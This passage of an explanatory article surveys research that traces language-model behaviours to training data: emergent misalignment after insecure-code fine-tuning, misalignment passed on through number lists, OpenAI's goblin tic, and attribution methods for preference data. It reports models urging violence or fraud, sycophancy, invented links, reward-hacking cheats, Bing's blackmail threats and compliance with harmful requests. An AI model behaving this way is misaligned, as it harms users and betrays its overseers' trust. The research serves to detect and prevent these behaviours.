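The image generator DALL-E 2 usually produced gibberish when asked for pictures with text in them. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then used the gibberish from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. When the phrase for birds was combined with a phrase for insects, some of the pictures showed birds eating insects.

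Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the insect phrase produced insects in only about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. They also acknowledged that many gibberish words gave random pictures, and that finding dependable ones took a lot of trial and error. If someone tries many nonsense words and reports only those that work, a few will seem to have a meaning by chance.

In a reply quoted in Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, researcher Benjamin Hilton objected that the meanings change with the prompt. When he added "3D render" to the phrase for insects, he got sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was random chance, or perhaps that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the scientific name of a species. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* develops the second idea. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae,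 the Latin name of a family of birds, and DALL-E 2 split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces before processing them. A nonsense word could therefore share pieces with real Latin names that appeared beside photographs of birds in the training data.

If that is right, the behaviour depends on the training data, which pairs real species names with pictures. The model would be responding to invented words that resemble those names, and searching the captions for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would find nothing. But Daras and Dimakis favoured a more general explanation, that the phrase happens to be close to "bird" in the numerical representation the system uses for text.

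Holtzman and colleagues point out that the claim of a hidden vocabulary is hard to reject, because a failed word shows only that that word has no fixed meaning. A more specific claim, that words built from pieces of Latin bird names tend to produce pictures of birds, would be easier to test. Researchers could invent several hundred such words and several hundred from other pieces, generate pictures for all of them, and have people who cannot see the prompts count the birds. More birds for the first group would support the Latin explanation. To show that the captions caused the effect, someone would also have to train a model on captions without the Latin names, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done for DALL-E 2.

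### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers have run that kind of training experiment on a more serious pattern. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. On a set of eight questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned, meaning malicious or hostile to human interests. Some recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and others called for the end of humanity, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind.

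Control experiments helped to identify the source. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally. So did a model fine-tuned on the insecure code when the user's requests were changed to ask for flawed code for a security class. This code was as flawed as the code in the original data, so the flaws alone cannot be the cause. The behaviour seems to depend on what the whole exchange implies about the assistant, which in the original data secretly gives its users dangerous code.

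Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models became broadly misaligned when trained on either type of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. One model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

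In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The training data contained only questions, and the model produced the wrong answers itself. It still became misaligned in several domains. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to bring out and may draw on something the model already represents.

To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining data and compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that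 pretraining taught the model what malicious characters are like, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it act like one. Searching only the pretraining data or only the fine-tuning data would therefore miss one source of the pattern.

The effect has limits. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. Training on flawed answers written by people rather than by a model had a broad effect only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

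Later studies give stronger evidence that the effect exists than of its size or cause. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports it in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that the reported rates depend heavily on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Many studies also fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, leaving out test questions from the same subject area as the training data.

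Twelve of the datasets had a harmless version with the same prompts and better answers, and training on these versions had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general, or the test questions, caused the misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage is a poor measure of what a dataset did. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences between individual models may be due to chance.

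They also describe the cause as unresolved. Some researchers attribute it to a malicious persona inside the model, some to the intention that the data implies, and others to the training process. The state of the model before fine-tuning also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the original model's activations on a test question could partly predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning.

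### A preference passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the data can at least see that the code is insecure. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes a case where the reader would see nothing unusual. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

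Misalignment could spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on insecure code to generate lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists still gave some misaligned answers.

The effect largely disappeared when the model that wrote the lists and the model that trained on them had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that if two models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step on any output of the first moves the second towards the first, whatever the output is about. Whether a list of numbers can pass on a preference for owls therefore depends on which model trains on it, and can't be determined by reading the list alone.

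A follow-up from the same year, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, found that most of the effect comes from a small number of tokens, at points where models with different preferences would have generated different numbers. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, also usually suppressed it. This makes the effect less likely to spread by accident, although developers often train models on text from earlier ones.

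### Why similar text is the wrong thing to look for

Searching training data by wording or meaning can miss the source of a behaviour even when the search works as intended. For example, if documents about car maintenance led a model to recommend robbing a bank, the search would return documents about bank robbery instead.

A controlled training comparison can trace a behaviour to training data that doesn't resemble it. A researcher trains two copies of a model in the same way, on data that differs in only one respect, and gives both the same test. If their outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in the data caused it. The evidence is stronger the more closely the two datasets match in other respects. Secure and insecure code may differ in length or style as well as safety, so the security class is a better control, because it keeps the same answers and changes only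 the request.

Training also involves chance, since the order of the examples affects the result. Training several models on each dataset shows how much models differ by chance alone. Testing general ability is also useful, since a model may give harmful answers only because training has made it less capable.

Such a comparison shows what a dataset can do to a particular model, but not that the same thing happened in a commercial model with a different history. Researchers usually cannot afford to repeat pretraining, so most of these experiments change only the fine-tuning data. Researchers also still have to guess which property to vary and what to measure. Betley and colleagues would have missed the effect of insecure code if they had only asked their model to write more code.

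### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is the most detailed public account of how a developer traced a model's odd habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, some users complained that it was too familiar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for the check to include both words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither rise seemed alarming at the time.

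Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did. If the model had just picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

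The Nerdy system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the conversation, asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference without any special training. But the rate had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training for this personality. It compared answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

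That did not explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations, so OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it, so the behaviour had apparently transferred.

OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop then made it worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then became fine-tuning data, which made goblins more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

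OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins and various other animals unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full, but relies on OpenAI for its account of the cause.

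This explanation is plausible, but most of its steps rest on correlations. Goblins are concentrated in Nerdy responses, but that doesn't establish what caused them. The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, with goblins as a side effect. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and scoring them again. Goblin rates rose in parallel with and without the prompt, which fits transfer, but another change during training could have raised both. The goblins in the fine-tuning data could be a result of the habit without having strengthened it.

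OpenAI's remedies also do not show whether the Nerdy reward caused the mentions. Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but they would also have fallen if the prompt alone were responsible. OpenAI made the other two changes together, so a later fall would not show which of them worked. Training two copies of a model identically except for the Nerdy reward would give the best evidence, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. The account is also the company's own, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the rewards and the training data.

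Even so, no outsider could have traced the pattern this far. Someone with only the pretraining corpus would have found many goblins in fantasy stories and might have stopped looking. Those stories would explain how the model knew the word, but not why it started putting goblins into answers about computer code.

### Why models overuse "delve"

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward studied a similar question without access to a developer's rewards. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, they identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", whose sudden rise in scientific abstracts was probably due to language models. They found no evidence that models overuse these words because of their architecture, algorithms or training data. A comparison of models was consistent with training on human feedback contributing to the overuse, but their experiment with human readers was inconclusive,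 partly because people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

Their later paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, makes a stronger case that human feedback contributes to the overuse. The comparison of Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions, described earlier, had already shown that most of the overuse arose after pretraining. Juzek and Ward then simulated the collection of human feedback by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without certain words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with the words. If the people who rated answers for Meta had the same preference, training on their ratings would make the words more frequent.

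That condition is the weak point, since the participants were not the original raters. But because the texts differed in the chosen words, the experiment can show that the words themselves affected the choice. OpenAI's reward audit does not test this, since it compared whole answers that may have differed in many other ways, but it did examine the reward that had actually trained the model. A complete explanation would need both kinds of evidence.

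A preference for familiar text, which *Verbalized Sampling* proposes as a reason for reduced variety, does not explain the frequency of "delve" well. Such a preference would favour words that already have a high probability under the base model, and "delve" was uncommon in scientific abstracts before people began using language models to help write them. Raters may have taken such words as a sign of careful or educated writing. If so, preference training made a rare word common even though few raters would have noticed it in any single answer.

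## Finding unexpected behaviours through post-training data

OpenAI could search its training data for mentions of goblins because a researcher had already noticed them in ChatGPT's answers. Developers also need to find behaviours that nobody has noticed yet, and preference data is a good place to look. If the preferred answers contain more tables or flattery than the rejected ones, the model can learn to produce more of them, whether or not anyone intended it.

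Researchers have two main ways to search for such differences without naming them first. They can examine the preference data before training and predict what the model will learn from it, or they can compare the model's answers before and after training and then look for preference pairs that favour the same change.

### What people choose between, and what they choose

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which are the ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer people choose. If both answers in every pair are polite, the data cannot show whether people prefer politeness.

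The method, which Movva and colleagues first released in October 2025, turns each answer into an embedding, subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which four are active on average for each pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activate it. A second model, given only the description, judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these judgements agree with its activations more than chance would explain. A regression then estimates how an answer's chance of being preferred varies with each remaining feature, after allowing for length.

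| Dataset | The answer... | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |

LMArena and HH-RLHF reward opposite things here, so a developer who combines them may train the model on contradictory signals. These findings are correlations, so people may be reacting to something else that occurs with the feature. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can still learn the feature from the correlation alone.

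The features capture much, but not all, of the preferences in the data. On average, they achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so the method reveals little about those. It is still useful for correcting data. When they relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena, the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

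Jiang and colleagues, whose method for comparing two sets of texts appeared earlier, also search a single dataset for concepts that occur together surprisingly often. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[*p*(both) / (*p*(first) × *p*(second))] / −log *p*(both)

The NPMI is 0 if the concepts are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 10 are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all the Croatian texts contain emojis. If the concepts were independent, 0.2 texts would have both on average, but here 10 do, so the NPMI is about 0.85. Many high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method keeps only pairs whose descriptions have little in common.

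Jiang and colleagues found mathematics problems with a special format in the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open model. The answers to these problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned to produce the phrase when prompted in that format. A search for the phrase would have found the same examples, but only if someone had already thought to search for it.

### Persona vectors

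The 2025 paper *Persona vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, starts from a trait that a researcher has named. It addresses changes in a model's apparent personality. Anthropic's summary of the work, also called *Persona vectors* (2025), gives the dramatic example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 adopted an alter ego called Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened them with blackmail.

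The researcher supplies a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). An automated procedure then records the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

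Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. According to the researchers' summary, *Persona vectors* focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also covers experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The Decoder reports that the models included Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

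The same vector can help to assess training data. If the answers in a dataset lie far along the sycophancy vector, training on them is likely to make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found strong correlations of this kind. But developers can only use this method to measure traits they have thought of, and few would have thought to build a vector for goblins.

### Testing thousands of features at once

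Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They test which of many features distinguish preferred from rejected answers, treat the strongest results as hypotheses about what a model will learn, and then train the model to check.

The researchers ran their main experiments on Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the supervised part of Dolci and fitted it with a sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features. Single features can be very narrow, so the researchers grouped those that tend to be active in the same texts. They kept 814 groups and applied them to 259,842 preference pairs.

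For each pair of answers, the test scores every group of features by averaging the scores of its features. A feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the preferred answer's tokens but at most 1% of the rejected answer's tokens, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.

Next, the method sorts the pairs by subject, using the features that are active in either answer. It ignores which answer is preferred, because using that information would build in the difference the test is meant to detect. Bhalla and colleagues then compare the average score of the pairs in each subject with the average of all other pairs. Comparing it with zero would be misleading because preferred answers may, for example, be longer and so activate more features in every subject.

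They attach a Welch test to each comparison, which allows the two groups of pairs to differ in size and spread:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is a group's average score, *s* is the standard deviation of its scores and *n* is its number of pairs. Suppose a subject has 1,000 pairs with an average score of 0.12, the other 99,000 pairs average 0.04, and both standard deviations are 0.5. The difference of 0.08 is then about five times what chance would typically produce.

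With 814 groups of features, even 100 subjects would require 81,400 comparisons, so some large values of *t* will occur by chance. Bhalla and colleagues rank the results by effect size and keep those that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. The sign check is lenient, since pure noise passes it half the time.

A second version of the test groups prompts by the features active in them and compares the preferred and rejected answers within each group. Grouping matters for features such as refusal. If the preferred answers refuse dangerous requests, the model learns caution, but if they refuse ordinary requests for advice, it learns to be unhelpful. An average over all prompts would combine these two effects.

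Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the preference pairs and measured how its use of each group of features changed. Predictions from the first version of the test explained 90% of the variation in these changes (*R*² = 0.9), while predictions from the prompt-based version explained 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising, since many groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

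An *R*² of 0.9 is impressive, but the prompts for this check came from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the result. The check therefore shows that the model picked up the measured differences on prompts like those in its training data, but not that the descriptions of those differences are right or that the changes carry over to other prompts.

### What the tests found in Dolci

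Many of the strongest results concerned formatting, stock refusals and the typical tone of an AI assistant, which run through the whole dataset. The most serious result was that in some pairs, the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by running standard safety tests on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each family, the model complied with more harmful requests after preference training than before.

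Before preference training, however, the models also refused harmless requests more often. The pairs may therefore have made the models more willing to answer in general, which helps with ordinary questions but is harmful with dangerous ones. A developer who measured only unnecessary refusals would have seen an improvement.

The prompt-based test revealed four narrower behaviours. The trained model agreed too readily with users who proposed speculative physics, wrote more fan fiction with questionable content, and was better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. It also added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented. All four behaviours increased during preference training.

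The general test would probably have missed these because they depend on the prompt. It could also miss a behaviour that takes up very little of each answer. For example, a single mention of a goblin in a 500-token answer would probably fall below the 1% threshold. The prompt-based test uses a feature's highest activation in the answer, so one strong occurrence can be enough to detect the behaviour.

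### Keeping a pattern out of the model

Finding an unwanted pattern in the data before training gives a developer the chance to stop the model from learning it. To explain how, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with rewards. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer is

*p*(after) ∝ *p*(before) × exp(*r*/*β*)

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β*, as in the earlier formula for the loss of variety, is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Training therefore tilts the original probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. The earlier formula is a special case, in which part of the reward depends on how familiar the text is.

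Suppose two answers are equally good and equally probable, but one uses bold type, which the preference data happens to reward by 0.2. If *β* is 0.1, the bold answer becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. Subtracting the 0.2 from the reward would leave the two answers equally probable.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the total reward as a sum of such contributions, one for each concept, and describe four ways to cancel one of them:

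| Method | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove examples or tokens that contain the pattern |
| Reward shaping | Subtract a score for the pattern from the reward |
| Activation steering | Push the model's activations towards the pattern |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the pattern |

Developers can suppress a pattern by steering the model towards it, or asking for it, during training. If the steering or the instruction already makes the pattern probable, training on the preferred answers changes the weights less. After training, the developer removes the steering or the instruction, and the pattern should mostly disappear.

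To test the methods, the researchers planted five traits in Dolci: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance, and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the supervised data. They also created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the preference data, in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. Training on the altered data produced all five traits, and goblins appeared in about half of the answers to one set of test questions. All four methods reduced the traits, but removing individual tokens worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness, which are not limited to particular words.

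This experiment tests the remedies but not the search, because Bhalla and colleagues knew which traits they had planted and used separate examples of each one to build the vector that detected it. The changes they predicted in the ordinary Dolci data are better evidence on whether the feature tests would have found the five traits without this help.

The remedies gave mixed results on the behaviours that Dolci itself produces. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best for bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. But trying to reduce one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, which suggests the methods acted on a general formatting style. Using scores from sparse autoencoder features was more selective but removed less formatting.

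Reward shaping improved safety most consistently. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in unnecessary refusals, and it could make the model more cautious than it was before preference training. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering worked poorly on the preferred answers, possibly because the model learned to counteract it. It worked better on the rejected answers.

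Even the best method gave a statistically reliable reduction in only one of the four narrower behaviours, the invented links. Removing the questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not stop the model from writing it. The supervised data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a habit that the model already had. The model was also highly sycophantic on general tests before preference training, and reward shaping hardly changed that. Removing a pattern from the preference pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear.

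### Matching changes in the answers to preference pairs

Tests of the data alone cannot reveal how the finished model will answer a particular prompt. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, therefore include the model's answers in the search. They take a prompt and collect one answer from the model before preference training and one from the model after it. Then they feed both answers to the earlier model and average its activations over each answer's tokens. The behaviour-change vector is the difference:

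behaviour-change vector = average for the new answer − average for the old answer

They represent each preference pair in the same way, again using the earlier model:

datapoint vector = average for the preferred answer − average for the rejected answer

The first vector shows how the model's answer changed, and the second shows the direction in which a preference pair should push the model. To compare them, Xiao and Aranguri use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

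cos(*v*, *d*) = (*v* · *d*) / (|*v*| × |*d*|)

Real models have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose their averages are (1, 2) for the old answer to a prompt and (4, 6) for the new one. Subtracting the old averages from the new gives the behaviour-change vector (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Suppose a preference pair has the datapoint vector (4, 3), which also has length 5. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. This pair probably pushed the model towards the new answer.

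With several prompts and several pairs, the similarities form a matrix:

| | Pair A (4, 3) | Pair B (−4, 3) | Pair C (−8, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| Prompt 2 (4, 3) | 1.00 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| Prompt 3 (−3, 4) | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Prompts 1 and 2 have similar rows, so the same training data seems to have changed the answers to both, even if the prompts share no words. Pair C pushes in the opposite direction. Swapping its preferred and rejected answers would change its vector to (8, 6) and its similarity to Prompt 1 from −0.96 to 0.96.

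Pair C's vector is also twice as long as Pair A's, but cosine similarity does not depend on length. A pair whose answers barely differ can therefore score as highly as one whose answers differ a lot. The score also doesn't account for the model having less to learn from a pair if it already favoured the preferred answer.

### Four clusters in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri applied the method to OLMo 2, whose developers had released the preference data and the versions of the model from before and after preference training. They took random samples of 350 user prompts and 350 preference pairs, calculated the matrix, and kept only rows and columns with at least one similarity above 0.4. They then grouped similar rows and similar columns using Ward's method, a standard clustering technique. It starts with every row in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least reduces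 the similarity within clusters.

A person then had to read the prompts, answers and preference pairs in each cluster and work out what they had in common. Xiao and Aranguri describe four clusters:

- After preference training, the model put more titles in bold.
- It gave longer answers to short greetings.
- It complied with some harmful requests that the earlier model had refused. In the matching preference pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.
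- The fourth cluster contains pairs that correctly prefer a refusal. They have strongly negative similarities with the same prompts, so they represent the opposite training signal rather than another behaviour.

Direct counts confirmed the two harmless changes. On 500 random prompts, the average number of bold markers per answer rose from about 1.1 to 6.1. On 16 greetings, the average answer grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. Xiao and Aranguri also repeated the clustering on eight larger random samples and report that the same clusters kept appearing, although they again judged this by reading the clusters.

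Examining the harmful answers showed that the trained model usually refused plain harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction about length or style. With such an instruction, about 7.6% of the smaller model's answers and 25% of the larger model's were harmful. The earlier version of the smaller model almost never complied, with or without the instruction. Ordinary safety tests could easily miss this behaviour because they usually present harmful requests without such instructions.

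The way the developers built the dataset probably explains this. They collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They then used the highest-graded answer as the preferred one and a randomly chosen answer as the rejected one. GPT-4o evidently sometimes graded a harmful answer above a refusal. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so the case is more realistic than one in which researchers train a model to misbehave and then try to detect the misbehaviour.

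### Retraining without the suspected pairs

If the method has found the right preference pairs, changing them should change the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri tested this on all 378,341 pairs used to train the smaller model. They collected 150 prompts that clearly triggered the harmful behaviour, calculated a behaviour-change vector for each, and averaged the vectors. They then ranked every pair by its similarity to this average. Finally, they repeated preference training after either removing the highest-ranked pairs or swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

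For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with a gradient-based method, which compares how training examples would adjust the model's weights. Another method asked a language model how toxic each answer was and ranked pairs by the difference. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining, which was originally 7.63%.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
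|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the activation method cut harmful answers by about 63%, and switching the same number cut them by 78%. Removing 30,000 random pairs had little effect, so the ranking identifies pairs that contribute to the behaviour.

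The 78% reduction needs more caution because switching 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers, by 35%. Much of the reduction may therefore come from switching any labels, rather than from the choice of pairs. Switching the selected pairs also lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 72.5% to 68.2%, and increased refusals of harmless requests. Random switching had about the same effects, which suggests that the wrong labels themselves caused them. Removing pairs left the mathematics score unchanged.

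The results also do not show that activation vectors are clearly better than the other rankings. With 3,000 pairs removed, both of the other methods did better. The gradient method reached 3.10% by removing 12,000 pairs, only slightly worse than the activation method's 2.86% with 30,000. The results for random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the outcome by a percentage point or more. The published confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, not this variation. Repeating each training run several times would show which differences between the methods are real.

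Cost is a stronger argument for the activation method. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all the pairs costs $30 with activation vectors, $320 with gradients and $500 with toxicity ratings. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts. In that search, two models each answered 8,000 prompts 100 times with an extra instruction and 100 times without it, and a language model rated all 3.2 million answers. The comparison with the gradient method is fair because it used the same 150 prompts, but ranking by toxicity does not need them.

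The largest reduction came from removing every pair with an answer from any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the answers. Harmful answers fell to 1.17%, a reduction of 85%. Xiao and Aranguri chose the four models that were most over-represented among the suspected pairs. For this test, they compared each pair with the 150 vectors separately and used its highest score. But those four models had written about 93,000 of the preferred answers, nearly a quarter of the dataset. Removing four randomly chosen models would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of models and how much from training on less of this data.

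### How far the methods apply

Both searches assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Good evidence supports this assumption for the harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. When Xiao and Aranguri added the averaged vector to the earlier model's activations, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction but hardly changed for requests without one. The vector therefore captured the formatting condition as well as harmfulness.

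Other behaviours may not have such a clear direction. Excessive agreement about physics combines a subject with a way of responding, and Bhalla and colleagues had trouble changing it separately from related behaviours. Averaging activations over an answer also favours patterns that run through the whole text, so changing one word of a long answer would shift the average very little, even if any reader would notice the change.

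The clustering can also miss rare behaviours because it works on small samples. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 350 prompts has only about a 30% chance of containing at least one such prompt, and a cluster needs several. A developer could sample more prompts or choose them from a suspicious subject, although choosing a subject partly gives up the advantage of not having to know what to look for.

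Human judgement is another weak point, because a cluster or group of features becomes a finding only when someone describes it. After a second user study in their work on the game Diplomacy, Yan and colleagues concluded that even features that seem interesting and helpful can be worse than useless to people. The bold type and longer greetings in OLMo 2 do not have this problem, because anyone can count them.

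Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model for only one behaviour, because every test requires a new round of preference training. They also applied the clustering to Olmo 3, where it led them to harmful role-play requests. On the prompts in that cluster, harmful answers rose from 39.3% before preference training to 70.0% after it. The search can therefore find a harmful change in a second model. However, they do not report retraining Olmo 3 without the matching pairs, so the cause is less certain than in OLMo 2.

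Bhalla and colleagues provide some support, since they found by a different method that the preference data for Olmo 3 weakens refusals. The two studies are not fully independent, because Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire is an author of both, and Bhalla and colleagues say that conversations with the Goodfire team led to their paper. Their work would also be difficult to repeat exactly, because the main text and the appendix give different model layers and training texts for the autoencoder.

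An outside group could repeat the feature tests with an open model and any public preference dataset. To repeat the clustering, it would need versions of the model from before and after preference training, along with the data used in between. Xiao and Aranguri describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive model family for which all of this is public. But the Apertus family is similarly open, so it would be a good choice for testing whether the method works on a model from different developers.

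## Estimating which training examples changed an output

Xiao and Aranguri removed preference pairs they suspected of causing harmful answers and retrained OLMo 2. Its harmful answers became rarer, so some of those pairs had helped cause them. The same comparison defines the influence of a single training example, which is how much a given output differs between a model trained with the example and one trained without it.

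Doing this for every example in a pretraining corpus would take too much compute. The English part of C4, a public web corpus, has 365 million passages, so testing them all would take 365 million training runs. Researchers instead use the finished model to estimate the results of those runs.

### The influence-function estimate

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They measure how fast the trained model would change if an example counted slightly more or less in training. We can then extend that rate in a straight line to predict the effect of removing the example altogether.

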